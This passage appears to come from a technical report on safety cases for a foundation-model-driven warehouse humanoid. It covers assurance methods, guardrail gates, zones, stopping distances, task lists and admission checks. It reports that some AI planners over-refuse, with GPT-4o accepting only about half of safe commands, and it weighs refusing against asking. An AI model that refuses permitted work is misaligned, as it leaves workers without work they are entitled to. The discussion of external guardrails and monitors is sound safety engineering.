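Until TS 22440 is ready, engineers can use other methods to make the safety argument for learned components. One is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021. It deals with one learned component at a time and has six stages: defining the component's role in the system, setting its safety requirements, and justifying the data, training, verification and deployment.

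The person detector might be required to detect anyone within 4 m, including people who are crouching or half hidden, in any lighting found in the aisles. The data must then include enough crouching and half-hidden people, and the verification must use images the developers didn't train on. AMLAS works well here because the detector's job is narrow enough to specify. It is much less useful for the foundation model, whose owner usually can't inspect the training data or write down everything the model should do.

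York's SACE (Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments), from 2022, covers the whole system. It starts from the operating context and the hazardous scenarios, and works down to the design and its verification. In one stage, engineers have to justify what happens when the system leaves its intended context, as the warehouse robot might when somebody props open the door to the public car park. SACE would provide the overall structure of the case, and AMLAS would provide the argument for the detector under Goal 1.1.2.

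UL 4600 is a standard for evaluating the safety cases of autonomous products, first published in 2020 and written mainly for self-driving cars. It has long lists of topics that a case must cover or give a reason for leaving out, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a notation. It also requires an independent assessment and indicators that would reveal a false claim once the product is in use. For example, if the warehouse case claims that the robot sits down safely 999 times in 1,000, someone must record how often it falls while sitting down.

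A manufacturer could use the three methods together, structuring the case with SACE, arguing for the detector with AMLAS, and checking for omissions with UL 4600. But UL 4600's lists reflect experience with roads, so they are less likely to cover hazards such as a robot falling while it carries a tote. None of the three methods specifies an acceptable miss rate for the detector.

### Separate guardrails or safer models?

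In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, published in February 2026, Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that safety belongs outside the model, though not everyone agrees. They propose a decision gate that examines plans before the robot starts and an action gate that limits its movements. The gates shouldn't share parameters or training objectives with the model, and should share as little training data as possible. Engineers could then test, audit and update each gate separately.

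The gates also have to work together. Kim, Chen and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might freeze the robot while it is still holding the pan. If the gates share information, the action gate can instead increase the robot's clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m, slow it down and send it to a counter farther from the child.

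The opposing view is that developers should train safety into the model. A gate can block only the dangers somebody has specified, whereas a foundation model may already associate damaged batteries with fire. Refusal training also almost eliminated completed unsafe tasks in the *HazardArena* trials, which is some evidence that training works.

Kim, Chen and colleagues accept that training improves typical behaviour. But they argue that it adds nothing to stop a bad decision from reaching the motors, so when the model misjudges an unfamiliar hazard, the robot acts on the mistake. The *HazardArena* trials don't refute this objection, because they didn't test unfamiliar hazards.

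But their own proposal has a similar weakness. A gate that judges what a plan means probably has to be a foundation model too, and they acknowledge that models from different companies can share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. Such a gate may also be slow, so the action gate has to restrict the robot until the answer arrives.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a different argument for layers, which is that the necessary information arrives at different times. Before the robot senses anything, software can check whether a supervisor is allowed to request a task. It can check whether the aisle is fit for the task only after the robot has sensed the aisle, and whether the robot is keeping its balance only while the robot moves. The paper argues that a single component performing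 all three checks would still contain the same three stages, but would hide them from the assessor.

Having three layers doesn't make the total risk small. If each layer's guarantee holds for 99% of plans, all three may hold for as few as 97%. At 1,000 instructions a day, a guarantee could fail for up to 30 plans a day, though most of those failures would hurt nobody.

For physical harm, the argument for separate guardrails is much stronger, because engineers can measure a stopping distance but can't show that training has removed every dangerous command. Training the model is more useful for semantic hazards, since no simple gate would recognise a smoking tote as a reason to stop. The developer should train the model to refuse in such cases. TR 5469 allows this at Level C, which includes AI that reduces risk further but whose failure doesn't make the risk unacceptable. Because the model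 is still Class III, the safety case shouldn't rely on its refusals. The risk from the damaged battery has to be acceptable even if the model tells the robot to carry the tote to the conveyor.

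## How do bounded zones protect people from a moving robot?

The warehouse humanoid is allowed to work in six picking aisles and on a strip of floor beside the conveyor. Keeping it there protects people elsewhere in the building, but not those walking in the same aisles, so engineers combine three kinds of zone. A fixed boundary is a line the robot may not cross, such as the doorway to the canteen. A protective field surrounds the robot and moves with it, and the robot stops when somebody enters the field. An area limit is a rule for one part of the floor. It might cap the speed near the packing benches, ban heavy totes on a ramp, or keep the robot out of an aisle where somebody is already picking.

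| Zone | What the robot has to sense | How dependable the sensing has to be | If the robot loses its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed boundary | Its own position, and how wrong that could be | PL d or so, if people beyond the line rely on it | It stops and waits for a person to restart it |
| Protective field | People inside the field, and its own speed | PL d, as on driverless trucks | The field still works, because its distances start at the robot |
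| Area limit | Which area it is in, its speed and load, and who else is there | Depends on the harm that the limit prevents | It applies the strictest limit on the site, or stops |

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, ties zones to sensing, and its approach is also useful for balancing robots. ISO (2023) distinguishes an operating zone, where the truck works, from a restricted zone, which is closed to unauthorised people, and a confined zone, which is closed to everybody. An operating hazard zone is a part of the operating zone where a person could be exposed to a hazard, such as where the truck picks up a load.

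The permitted speed depends on how well the truck detects people. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021) reproduces part of the zone table from the standard's previous edition. With more than half a metre of clearance on both sides and ahead, a truck may travel at its full rated speed if it detects people at PL d. If the detection is muted (temporarily switched off), the limit falls to 0.3 m/s and the floor needs markings or extra warnings.

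TÜV Rheinland also points out that the standard requires the truck to stop before it touches a stationary person, but doesn't cover people who approach the truck or step sideways into its path. The humanoid will meet such people most often, so its safety case has to deal with them separately.

### Knowing where the robot is

A robot can keep to a fixed boundary only as accurately as it knows its own position. Most mobile robots estimate their position by matching laser scans or camera images to a map. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level* that these robots often lack a protection level, which is a bound on how far off the position estimate could be. Satellite navigation has used such bounds for years. Robots that do estimate their error tend to underestimate it, because the usual methods assume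 that sensor noise is small and follows a simple distribution.

Zhu and colleagues instead assume only that each sensor error stays within a stated limit, and calculate a region that must then contain the robot. In their experiments, the true position was always inside the region. If the region extended 0.4 m from the estimated position, the humanoid would have to treat every fixed boundary as 0.4 m closer than the map shows. The guarantee holds only while errors stay within the stated limits, and a shelf that somebody moved last night may produce errors that no sensor specification covers.

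Robots also have difficulty working out their position in picking aisles. *Toward Certifying Maps for Safe Registration-based Localization Under Adverse Conditions* (2023) notes that tunnel-like surroundings tend to give bad position estimates. In a long aisle of identical racks, a laser scan shows how far the robot is from the shelves on either side but gives little information about how far along the aisle it is. The paper also describes a measure called hazardously misleading information, the probability that the position estimate is dangerously wrong and no fault alarm has gone off. A safety case for a fixed boundary needs a figure for this probability, and average accuracy can't replace it.

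Pepperl+Fuchs' *Precise Docking and Reliable Identification of AGVs* describes a position sensor certified to SIL 3 and PL e, a camera that reads coded tape on the floor. It works only where there is tape, and its reading window is 120 by 80 mm. The advertised accuracy of 0.2 mm is labelled "non-safe", so a designer can't use that figure in a safety calculation. A wheeled cart can hold the camera steady above the tape, but a humanoid's body sways and its feet leave the floor. Codes at the entrance to each aisle would probably suit a humanoid better, because it could pause there and confirm which aisle it is about to enter.

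A light curtain across the end of the aisle avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a map. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes one on the open side of a humanoid's work cell at Siemens. It triggers a stop when a person enters or the robot tries to leave.

The robot must detect when it has lost track of its position. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) describes a supervisor program that brakes if the estimated position or heading jumps, or if position data stop arriving for too long. The robot then stays stopped, even if the data return. This catches sudden faults but could miss slow ones, such as an estimate that drifts by 1 cm a second and is 60 cm off after a minute. *Information Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a method that aims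 to prevent the loss by keeping the robot out of states in which its measurements no longer fix its position. The method was tested on a simple model of a moving point and a few beacons, a much simpler setting than a humanoid moving between racks.

### How much room a walking robot needs

A protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop before contact with a person. On wheeled robots the field changes with speed. Packaging World describes a safety laser scanner from the automation company Pilz that can switch between up to 70 fields, with longer fields at higher speeds. The speed measurement then becomes part of the safety function, because a wrong reading could select a field that is too short.

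The formula for the bolted arm also gives the size of the humanoid's field. The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from a real product. The robot walks at 1.2 m/s, reacts in 0.3 seconds and needs another 1.5 seconds to reach a stable posture. A person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, and the allowances for reach and measurement error total 0.3 m.

- The person walks 1.6 × (0.3 + 1.5) = 2.88 m.
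- The robot travels 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 m before it begins to slow down.
- It travels another 0.90 m while slowing, if it slows evenly.
- The allowances add 0.30 m.

The separation distance is 2.88 + 0.36 + 0.90 + 0.30 = 4.44 m, nearly four times that of the bolted arm. This assumes that the robot stays upright. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, excludes risks from gravity falls, so the designer has to add the reach of a fall separately. Adding the robot's height of 1.63 m brings the total to about 6.1 m, or more if the robot is holding a tote in front of it.

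In an aisle 3 m wide, nobody can walk past the robot while it is moving, because even a person against the opposite shelf would be less than 3 m away. The robot needs about 12 m of empty aisle, 6.1 m in front and 6.1 m behind. When somebody walks towards it, it has to sit down, wait until they are 6.1 m past it, and stand up again, which takes about ten seconds in all. Six such meetings an hour take up one minute of its working time, and 60 take up ten. But a worker who spends ten minutes picking from a shelf 5 m away stops the robot for all ten minutes. The operator would do better to set an occupancy limit that reserves each aisle for either the robot or people at any one time.

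Slowing the robot down has a limited effect on the separation distance, because most of that distance is what the person walks. At 0.3 m/s, with the same reaction and settling times, it is still 3.5 m before the allowance for a fall. Cutting the settling time from 1.5 to 0.5 seconds at full speed reduces it to 2.24 m. A buyer who wants a robot that can share an aisle with people should therefore ask how quickly it reaches a stable posture before asking about its minimum walking speed.

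The 0.3 m of allowances may also be too small. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), guidance from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, applies the current ISO 13855 to a camera system that monitors a volume of space. If the system reliably detects only objects at least 200 mm across, roughly a human torso, the designer must allow 850 mm for an outstretched arm, 200 mm for the size of object it can detect and, in DGUV's example, 50 mm for error in the person's position, a total of 1.10 m. This would increase the humanoid's distance from 4.44 m to 5.24 m, or 6.9 m with a fall. A moving machine may need further additions for error in its own position and for brakes that weaken over time. A humanoid with hot motors or a low battery has a problem similar to weakening brakes. According to ISO, the standard also doesn't cover people who run. Somebody running at 3 m/s would cover 5.4 m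 while the robot settles, instead of 2.88 m.

Very few people have published measurements of how a humanoid stops. Ding and colleagues worked with a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, which moved small cubes beside a conveyor in a space of 3 by 1.5 m. Everything up to the stop command uses established safety components, and most of them are fast. For example, the light curtain takes 11 milliseconds and the safety controller 15 to 40. The robot then takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, depending largely on when the command arrives. With both feet down it can slow quickly, but in mid-step it generally has to put its foot down before it can stand still, so the designer has to use the slowest stopping time.

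They give the worst-case response time as about 1.1 seconds, which appears to include the wireless delay they measured, at most 39 milliseconds. If the delay reached the configured limit of 192 milliseconds, after which the robot stops by itself, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds. Even in 1.1 seconds, a person walks 1.76 m, more than the shorter side of the cell.

Ding and colleagues also cut communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but a robot that fell once in every ten stops could plausibly produce the same result. They do not claim a performance level for the whole system, because nobody has established how often the robot's balance software fails. A bolted arm instead completes its stop with a pair of switches that cut the power, which have a failure rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour in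 a Siemens reference design.

### Slowing down before a boundary

A robot that walks at full speed up to a boundary and then stops dead will either overshoot or fall. A control barrier function makes it slow down on the way. In its simplest form, the permitted speed towards the boundary is at most a constant times the distance left:

v ≤ k × d

If k is 1 per second and the robot is 0.5 m from the boundary, it can approach it at up to 0.5 m/s. At 0.2 m the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at the boundary it is zero. A robot that follows the limit exactly covers about 63% of the remaining distance each second, so it keeps getting closer without crossing the boundary.

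The safety channel applies this limit as a filter on every command from the foundation model. Suppose the model commands the robot to walk diagonally, at 0.6 m/s towards the boundary and 1.0 m/s along it. When the robot is 0.5 m from the boundary, the filter reduces the commanded speed towards the boundary to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the robot can follow the speed limit. A wheeled robot on a dry floor nearly can. The humanoid needs 0.36 + 0.90 = 1.26 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, but with k at 1 per second the rule still allows that speed 1.2 m from the line. If the robot had to stop there, it would cross the line by 6 cm. It also can't change its speed freely in mid-step.

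A balancing robot therefore needs a smaller constant and a margin m for its sway, its next step and the error in its position:

v ≤ k × (d − m)

With k at 0.5 per second and a margin of 0.3 m, the speed limit 0.5 m from the boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.1 m/s. If people might be standing just beyond the boundary, the margin must also include 1.63 m for a fall. As a result, the robot moves very slowly whenever it works near a boundary, and the edge of the permitted floor becomes hard to use.

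Barrier functions work better for fixed lines on the floor than for people, because people move. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the distance shrinks even when the robot stands still, and the rule becomes v ≤ k × d − 1.6. With k at 1 per second, the robot may approach at 0.4 m/s when the person is 2 m away, but closer than 1.6 m it would have to walk backwards. It needs to be sitting down long before that, so the separation distance still determines when it stops for a person. Bensalem and colleagues add that the guarantees of barrier functions weaken when assumptions about the surroundings fail during operation, for example when oil on the floor doubles the robot's stopping distance.

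### Cameras outside the robot

No speed limit is enough to protect people at a blind corner. If someone steps out from behind a rack 2 m away, the robot can't come to rest in time, so it needs an earlier warning, for instance from ceiling cameras.

NVIDIA calls its warehouse-camera system outside-in safety, and its main example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. Cameras around the loading area track people and the forklift. When the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the system mutes the forklift's onboard protection and lets it work at full speed. The system restores the protection as soon as a worker enters the area, or when its image monitor detects a problem such as steam in front of a camera. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept,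 but that inspection doesn't certify any particular installation.

Missing a worker is a more dangerous error for ceiling cameras that can mute a forklift's onboard sensors. If the cameras only add warnings, the onboard sensors may still stop the forklift, but if the cameras have muted those sensors, nothing is left to stop it. The cameras and their software should therefore be at least as dependable as the protection they switch off.

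Timing matters just as much, because each extra half-second of delay adds 1.4 m to the humanoid's separation distance. NVIDIA's software sensibly discards reports that arrive too late, but a discarded report could be the one about the worker. The forklift therefore has to switch its own protection back on when reports are missing, and NVIDIA's monitor does check for lost connections. *6G Empowering Future Robotics* (2026) proposes that every zone signal sent over a network should have a stated maximum delay, delivery reliability and minimum update rate, and a plan for when the network can't meet them.

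In the warehouse, ceiling cameras would be most useful for covering blind corners and enforcing the occupancy limit. The case for letting them mute the humanoid's protection is weaker, because a worker who enters a picking aisle may already be within 6.1 m of the robot, whereas one who enters the loading area still has to get into the trailer to reach the forklift.

Outside systems can also close part of the floor temporarily. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) studies "dead zones", small areas that restrict robots around a local problem, such as a spill, while the rest of the fleet keeps working. It assumes that these zones cover less than 1% of the floor, since larger ones increasingly get in the way of the other robots. Closing a 3 by 20 m aisle (60 m²) would stay under that limit only in a warehouse larger than 6,000 m². The study's safety condition is that robots don't collide with one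 another, so a site would still need separate protection for people.

### Zones that a model draws for itself

Somebody has to draw each of the zones described so far, and nobody is likely to have drawn one around a wet floor sign that a cleaner put out five minutes ago. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that tries to draw such zones automatically.

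A vision-language model looks at the robot's camera images and writes rules that mark regions as unsafe, such as "around the wet floor sign", or safe, such as "on the floor". Other software finds the sign in the image, works out where it is in the room, and marks a grid of 20 cm squares as safe or unsafe. A barrier function then keeps the robot out of the unsafe squares. The function's constant is 0.25 per second, so a robot walking at 1.2 m/s would start to slow 4.8 m from the edge of an unsafe area.

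CORE was tested in 60 simulated trials set in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. In half of them, the planner deliberately steered the robot somewhere it shouldn't go, such as past a line of traffic cones. CORE did the right thing in 95% of the trials, compared with 55% for a version that had to write its rules before seeing the place. Ordinary obstacle avoidance scored 50%, because it let every harmless trip through and stopped none of the others. A robot can walk through the gaps in a line of cones without hitting anything, so a safety system has to recognise that the line marks a boundary.

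The team then ran 30 trials in a laboratory on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot. CORE succeeded in 86.6% of them, preventing 13 of the 15 unsafe trips and allowing 13 of the 15 harmless ones. One failure came from a rule that was too strict, and the rest came from objects that the software missed or located incorrectly. The barrier function enforced every boundary that the software gave it.

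CORE is also slow. The model takes about four seconds to produce its rules, and in that time the humanoid walks almost 5 m and a person more than 6 m. CORE could cope with cones or a wet floor, but not with somebody stepping out of an aisle. In some of the simulated failures, the model recognised the danger only after the robot had gone too far. Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a guarantee that the robot will complete at least 90% of its trips safely, provided their estimate of how often the model detects dangers is sound. If the humanoid met such a hazard on each of 200 trips a day, the guarantee would still allow 20 unsafe trips a day.

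CORE would still be worth having in the warehouse, but only if its rules could shrink the permitted floor and never enlarge it. If CORE then missed a wet floor sign, the robot would still be limited to the zones that engineers had already approved. False alarms would cause delays, and these could be long, since CORE blocked 2 of 15 harmless trips.

### Software or fences?

Supporters of programmable zones argue that a robot whose work keeps changing needs boundaries that can change with it. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, describes fixed cages as the bottleneck and calls for a "virtual, programmable cage" that updates in real time. He is a founder of 3Laws, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Fraunhofer IOSB's *SafeInLoc* makes a similar case for a system that locates people and machines with cameras and radio tags and lets staff redraw zones in a web application.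 It says the system will shorten stoppages and lower costs but gives no figures. The system is still a demonstrator, and a certified version is a long-term aim, according to Flowcate's *SafeInLoc*.

A fence works in a power cut, needs no estimate of anybody's position, and is visible to everyone, whereas a programmable zone is invisible unless somebody marks it. DGUV describes experiments in which people did assembly work next to a robot in virtual reality. Cautious people kept extra distance from the detection zone, while others planned their routes around it and accepted setting it off if that didn't slow them down much. Floor markings alone may not be enough, but markings combined with warning areas worked well. Warehouse workers would probably learn just as quickly how close they can get to the humanoid before it sits down.

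A fence can't let people and the robot use the same aisle, and sharing the aisle is the reason to buy this robot instead of fencing off a conventional one. It is sensible to use physical barriers where the boundary never moves and a mistake would be severe, such as at a staircase or the door to the public car park, and software boundaries in the parts of the building where the layout changes. A staircase barrier has to be strong enough to hold a 66 kg robot that falls against it.

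The most serious objection to programmable zones is that enforcing a boundary does not protect people if the boundary is in the wrong place. If a faulty map puts the robot one aisle to the left of where it is, the barrier function will enforce the edge of the wrong aisle, and every log will record the robot as inside its zone. A supervisor can cause the same problem, with no fault in the robot, by redrawing a zone on an outdated floor plan. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites CORE's failures as evidence that the weak point is understanding the scene and placing the boundary, not enforcing it. It also describes a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord is caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can pull the pitcher off the table while staying well clear of it.

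The objection applies to some zones more than others. A protective field measures the distance from the robot to the person directly, so an error in the map can't move it. The claim that the robot won't hit people in the aisles should therefore rest on the protective field. Fixed boundaries and area limits need a check that doesn't use the robot's own map. One simple check is to tape the boundary on the floor and, at the start of each shift, order the robot to walk across the line while everyone stands clear. If it stops on the wrong side of the tape, the zone is in the wrong place.

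## How does a list of permitted tasks limit the robot?

A robot can stay inside its zones and still do something dangerous. In a picking aisle, for example, the warehouse humanoid could drag a pallet, hold a ladder or stack totes against a fire door. Engineers therefore also give it a list of permitted tasks, and software blocks any task that isn't on the list.

The strictest kind of list is a fixed menu. A supervisor taps one of a dozen buttons, such as "aisle 3 to conveyor", and engineers have analysed what each button does. This avoids the risk of a language model misinterpreting an instruction, but leaves little reason to use one.

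A looser list consists of prepared skills with bounded parameters. The supervisor says what they want, and the model fills in a form with the name of a skill, the tote, the starting place and the destination. The model can choose any values within the limits, so one skill on the list covers thousands of different trips.

The loosest kind of system accepts instructions in free language and translates them into permitted skills. A supervisor might say "get the returns out before the lorry comes", and the model would have to build a plan from skills on the list. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a similar system, LIMP, which translates an instruction into explicit task constraints and a map of the objects involved, and people can inspect this interpretation. Engineers know every skill in a plan built from the list, but they may never have seen them used in that order.

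A vision-language-action (VLA) model doesn't name a skill before it moves the robot, so it needs one more restriction. Engineers can withhold the worker's own words and send the model only a fixed instruction for each approved skill.

### A sample entry

The words "carry tote" are too vague to test, so each entry needs limits. The values below are illustrative.

| Field | Limit for "carry tote" |
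|---|---|
| Object | Closed totes of two approved types, with a readable label |
| Load | At most 15 kg, including the tote |
| Route | From a shelf in one of the six picking aisles to the conveyor, or back |
| Speed | At most 1.2 m/s, and 0.5 m/s beside the conveyor |
| People | Nobody else in the aisle, and a protective stop if anyone comes within 6.7 m |
| Requesters | Supervisors and pickers who are on shift and logged in |
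| Before the start | Empty hands, a known position and at least 30% battery |
| Throughout | Both hands on the tote, and the tote within 15 degrees of level |
| Abort if | The tote slips, or the robot loses its position |
| At the end | The tote rests fully on the shelf or conveyor, and the robot's hands are empty |

The 6.7 m is the 6.1 m worked out earlier for a walking humanoid, plus 0.6 m for the tote in front of it. The rows on conditions before the task, during it and for aborting it follow the "task safety contracts" in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. These contracts contain guards (conditions that must hold before an action), invariants (conditions that must hold throughout) and abort conditions.

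An entry like this again gives engineers a limited range of conditions to test. They can test how the robot stops with a 15 kg load at 1.2 m/s, and they don't need to test it with a pallet.

### The admission check

Before the robot moves, the admission check determines whether the requested task is permitted under current conditions. Suppose a supervisor says, "Take tote 214 from aisle 3 to the conveyor."

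1. The model interprets the request and fills in the form: carry tote, number 214, from aisle 3, to the conveyor.
2. Ordinary software looks for the skill on the list and finds "carry tote".
3. The software checks the parameters. The stock database lists tote 214 as an approved type weighing 11 kg, and the entry includes both places.
4. It checks present conditions. Aisle 3 is empty and reserved for the robot, the robot's hands are empty, and its battery is at 70%.
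5. It checks the requester's authority. The supervisor is on shift and has logged in on a handset.
6. It checks rules that depend on what happened earlier. For example, nobody has reported a spill in aisle 3 that still needs cleaning.
7. The robot acts, asks or refuses. This request has passed every check, so the robot sets off.

The instruction "Clear the aisle" can't pass the third step because the supervisor hasn't named an aisle or a tote, which leaves blanks in the form. The robot should ask a specific question, such as "Shall I take the two totes on the floor of aisle 3 to the conveyor?" The answer must then go through the whole check, because it may contain a new request.

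"Take the tote of damaged returns to the charging bay" also fails at the third step, but here the robot refuses. The skill is on the list and the tote is light enough, but the charging bay isn't a permitted destination. This check works without any information about the swollen battery, but because it is so simple, it would also stop the robot from delivering harmless returns there.

The model can still misinterpret an instruction. If the supervisor says "don't take tote 214 yet" and the model misses the "don't", the form still looks valid and the robot sets off. But the main benefit of the list is that such a mistake can only produce a task that engineers have already analysed.

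Present conditions matter because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out, the same action can have different consequences in different circumstances. The check may also allow only part of a request, or allow it with conditions. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who asks a robot to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. A corridor to another room is badly lit, so the robot may use it only below a set speed.

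They would check authority before the robot senses anything, because verifying a login doesn't require a camera. Either order works as long as the robot doesn't move until every check has passed. They also derive limits from the requester's role, so a trainee might only be allowed to request the same trip at half speed.

Permission to request a task should not include permission to change the rules. Tsai and colleagues describe a homeowner who closes a room to the robot and a guest who then asks it to fetch something from there. The robot can refuse the guest's request, which does not reopen the room. Similarly, a warning label can alert the robot to a hazard but cannot lift a restriction. In the warehouse, a handwritten sign that reads "robots may use the fire exit today" should not change the robot's permissions.

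The check also goes out of date. If somebody walks into aisle 3 five seconds after the robot sets off, the software admitted the task correctly, but the robot now depends on its protective field to avoid hitting that person.

### Safe steps, dangerous sequences

A list makes it possible to analyse every task, but tasks can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the humanoid returns three 15 kg totes from the conveyor to the same shelf, which can hold 40 kg. Each trip complies with the list entry, but the third overloads the shelf.

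Even a short list of permitted tasks allows many combinations. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a production cell with 14 skills that act on the world and 18 named places. If every skill could be used at every place, there would be 14 × 18 = 252 single steps. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each could assess them all in 42 hours. There would be 252³, or about 16 million, sequences of three steps, and assessing them at ten minutes each would take roughly 2.7 million hours.

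This is an upper bound, because the robot can't put down something it isn't holding and some skills don't involve a place. Restricting whole tasks reduces the number much further. If the warehouse robot may only carry totes between the conveyor and any of six aisles, in either direction, it has 12 kinds of trip and 1,728 sequences of three trips. An engineer could assess those in 288 hours.

A better approach would be to require every trip to end with the robot's hands empty and the tote securely placed. The next trip would then start from nearly the same conditions whatever came before, so most sequences of trips would not matter. Engineers would only need to look for effects that build up or persist, such as weight on a shelf or liquid on the floor.

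A robot that completes a permitted task may still leave the place unsafe. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, has a separate category for unstable or otherwise unsafe conditions that remain after a robot has nominally completed its task. In the warehouse, one such condition is a tote that overhangs the edge of a shelf by half its length.

### Rules about order

Engineers can write rules for sequences in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. It has a few basic operators. G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not", and W means that one condition holds until another becomes true, if it ever does. Three rules for the warehouse might be:

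- G ¬(tote at fire door): the robot never leaves a tote at the fire door.
- ¬(enter aisle) W (aisle confirmed empty): the robot stays out until somebody confirms that the aisle is empty.
- G (holding tote → F tote set down): whenever the robot picks up a tote, it eventually sets it down.

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that enforces such rules on a language-model planner. People write the rules in English, a language model translates them into logic, and an expert checks the translation. Software then turns the rules into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. For the overloaded shelf, the states could be zero, one and two totes, with no permitted move to three.

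Each time the planner proposes an action, the software follows the corresponding move in the automaton. If the move breaks a rule, or makes it impossible to satisfy all the rules later, the software blocks the action and sends the planner the rule that caused the problem. The planner then proposes a different action.

The expert's check matters because small differences in logic are easy to miss. For example, the English word "until" can be translated into logic in two ways. Suppose a robot must not pick up a pie until the fish is in the freezer. Under the weak version, W, the robot can ignore both. Under the strong version, U, it must put the fish away before it can finish its work, even if nobody wanted the pie.

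Yang and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms, and the other also covered objects. A run counted as safe if the robot broke no rules.

| System | Safe runs, rooms only | Safe runs, rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 38% | 30% |
| Planner given the rules in English | 56% | 56% |
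| Safety Chip, translation unchecked | 84% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, translation checked by an expert | 100% | 100% |

With checked rules, the planner still completed 98% of its tasks. On a real Spot robot with up to ten rules per task, the system again kept every run safe, compared with 34% for the planner that only received the rules in English. These experiments used GPT-4, and current models would probably follow English rules better. The automaton's advantage is that it doesn't depend on which model proposes the action.

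But the guarantee assumes that the software always has correct information about which conditions are true and what each action will change. In simulation it could read this from the simulator, but in the warehouse it would have to rely on sensors. If a camera misses the second tote on the shelf, the automaton will count one and permit another. Yang and colleagues also assumed that nothing would fail mechanically in the Spot trials.

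Temporal logic also helps only with known hazards. The shelf rule prevents a collapse only if an engineer knew that the shelf could hold 40 kg.

Researchers have since extended the idea to learned motion. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026), a learned policy proposes several short movements, and another model predicts which conditions each would change. The controller picks the movement most likely to make progress towards satisfying the rules. This method doesn't need a fixed plan of named skills, but it gives weaker protection than blocking a known action because the predictions can be wrong.

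### Act, ask or refuse

An admission check that can only accept or reject commands handles unclear ones badly. SafeGate, the system that uses the task safety contracts, can also defer to a person. In a test on 230 commands, it accepted none of the unsafe ones and 92.8% of the safe ones, but it deferred on only 28% of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4o with a simple prompt deferred on 91% of the ambiguous commands but accepted only 52% of the safe ones, which would be too few for routine work in a warehouse.

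CATWAY (Derner, November 2026) makes the trade-off explicit by sorting instructions into clear, ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe, and assigning a penalty to every combination of instruction type and response.

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for executing it, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, so the robot asks. If clear and unsafe are the only two possibilities, the robot executes the instruction when the chance that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

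To estimate the probabilities, CATWAY has a language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk once. A statistical model combines the answers. The ratings are useful because the ten classifications usually agree, even when they are wrong. For two of the six model configurations, a version that used only the classifications never executed a clear instruction.

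Derner fitted CATWAY on 432 household instructions, then tested it unchanged on other household tasks, a production cell with a robot arm, a delivery robot in a research building, and navigation in a smart home. The production cell and the delivery robot each had ten safety rules, including who may give commands. Derner tested each of these two with 25 tasks, each written in four versions, one for each type of instruction. The tests used three small models, each with and without a reasoning step.

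CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six configurations, even when a scripted user insisted. It was also more cautious with clear household instructions, executing 72% of them, compared with 92% when the same models were simply prompted to choose between executing, asking and refusing. With that simple prompt, the models executed only one unsafe instruction in 852 attempts, so these results don't show that CATWAY is safer. CATWAY's average penalty on household instructions was much lower, at 0.28 instead of 0.83, mainly because it made fewer mistakes with ambiguous or infeasible instructions.

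Zero failures in 142 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2.1%. At 2.1%, if workers made five unsafe requests a day, about one would get through every ten days. All the decisions were about text, and no robot carried out a plan, even in simulation. Derner drafted the instructions for the cell and the delivery robot with an AI model from the same family as one of the models tested, and was the only person to check them.

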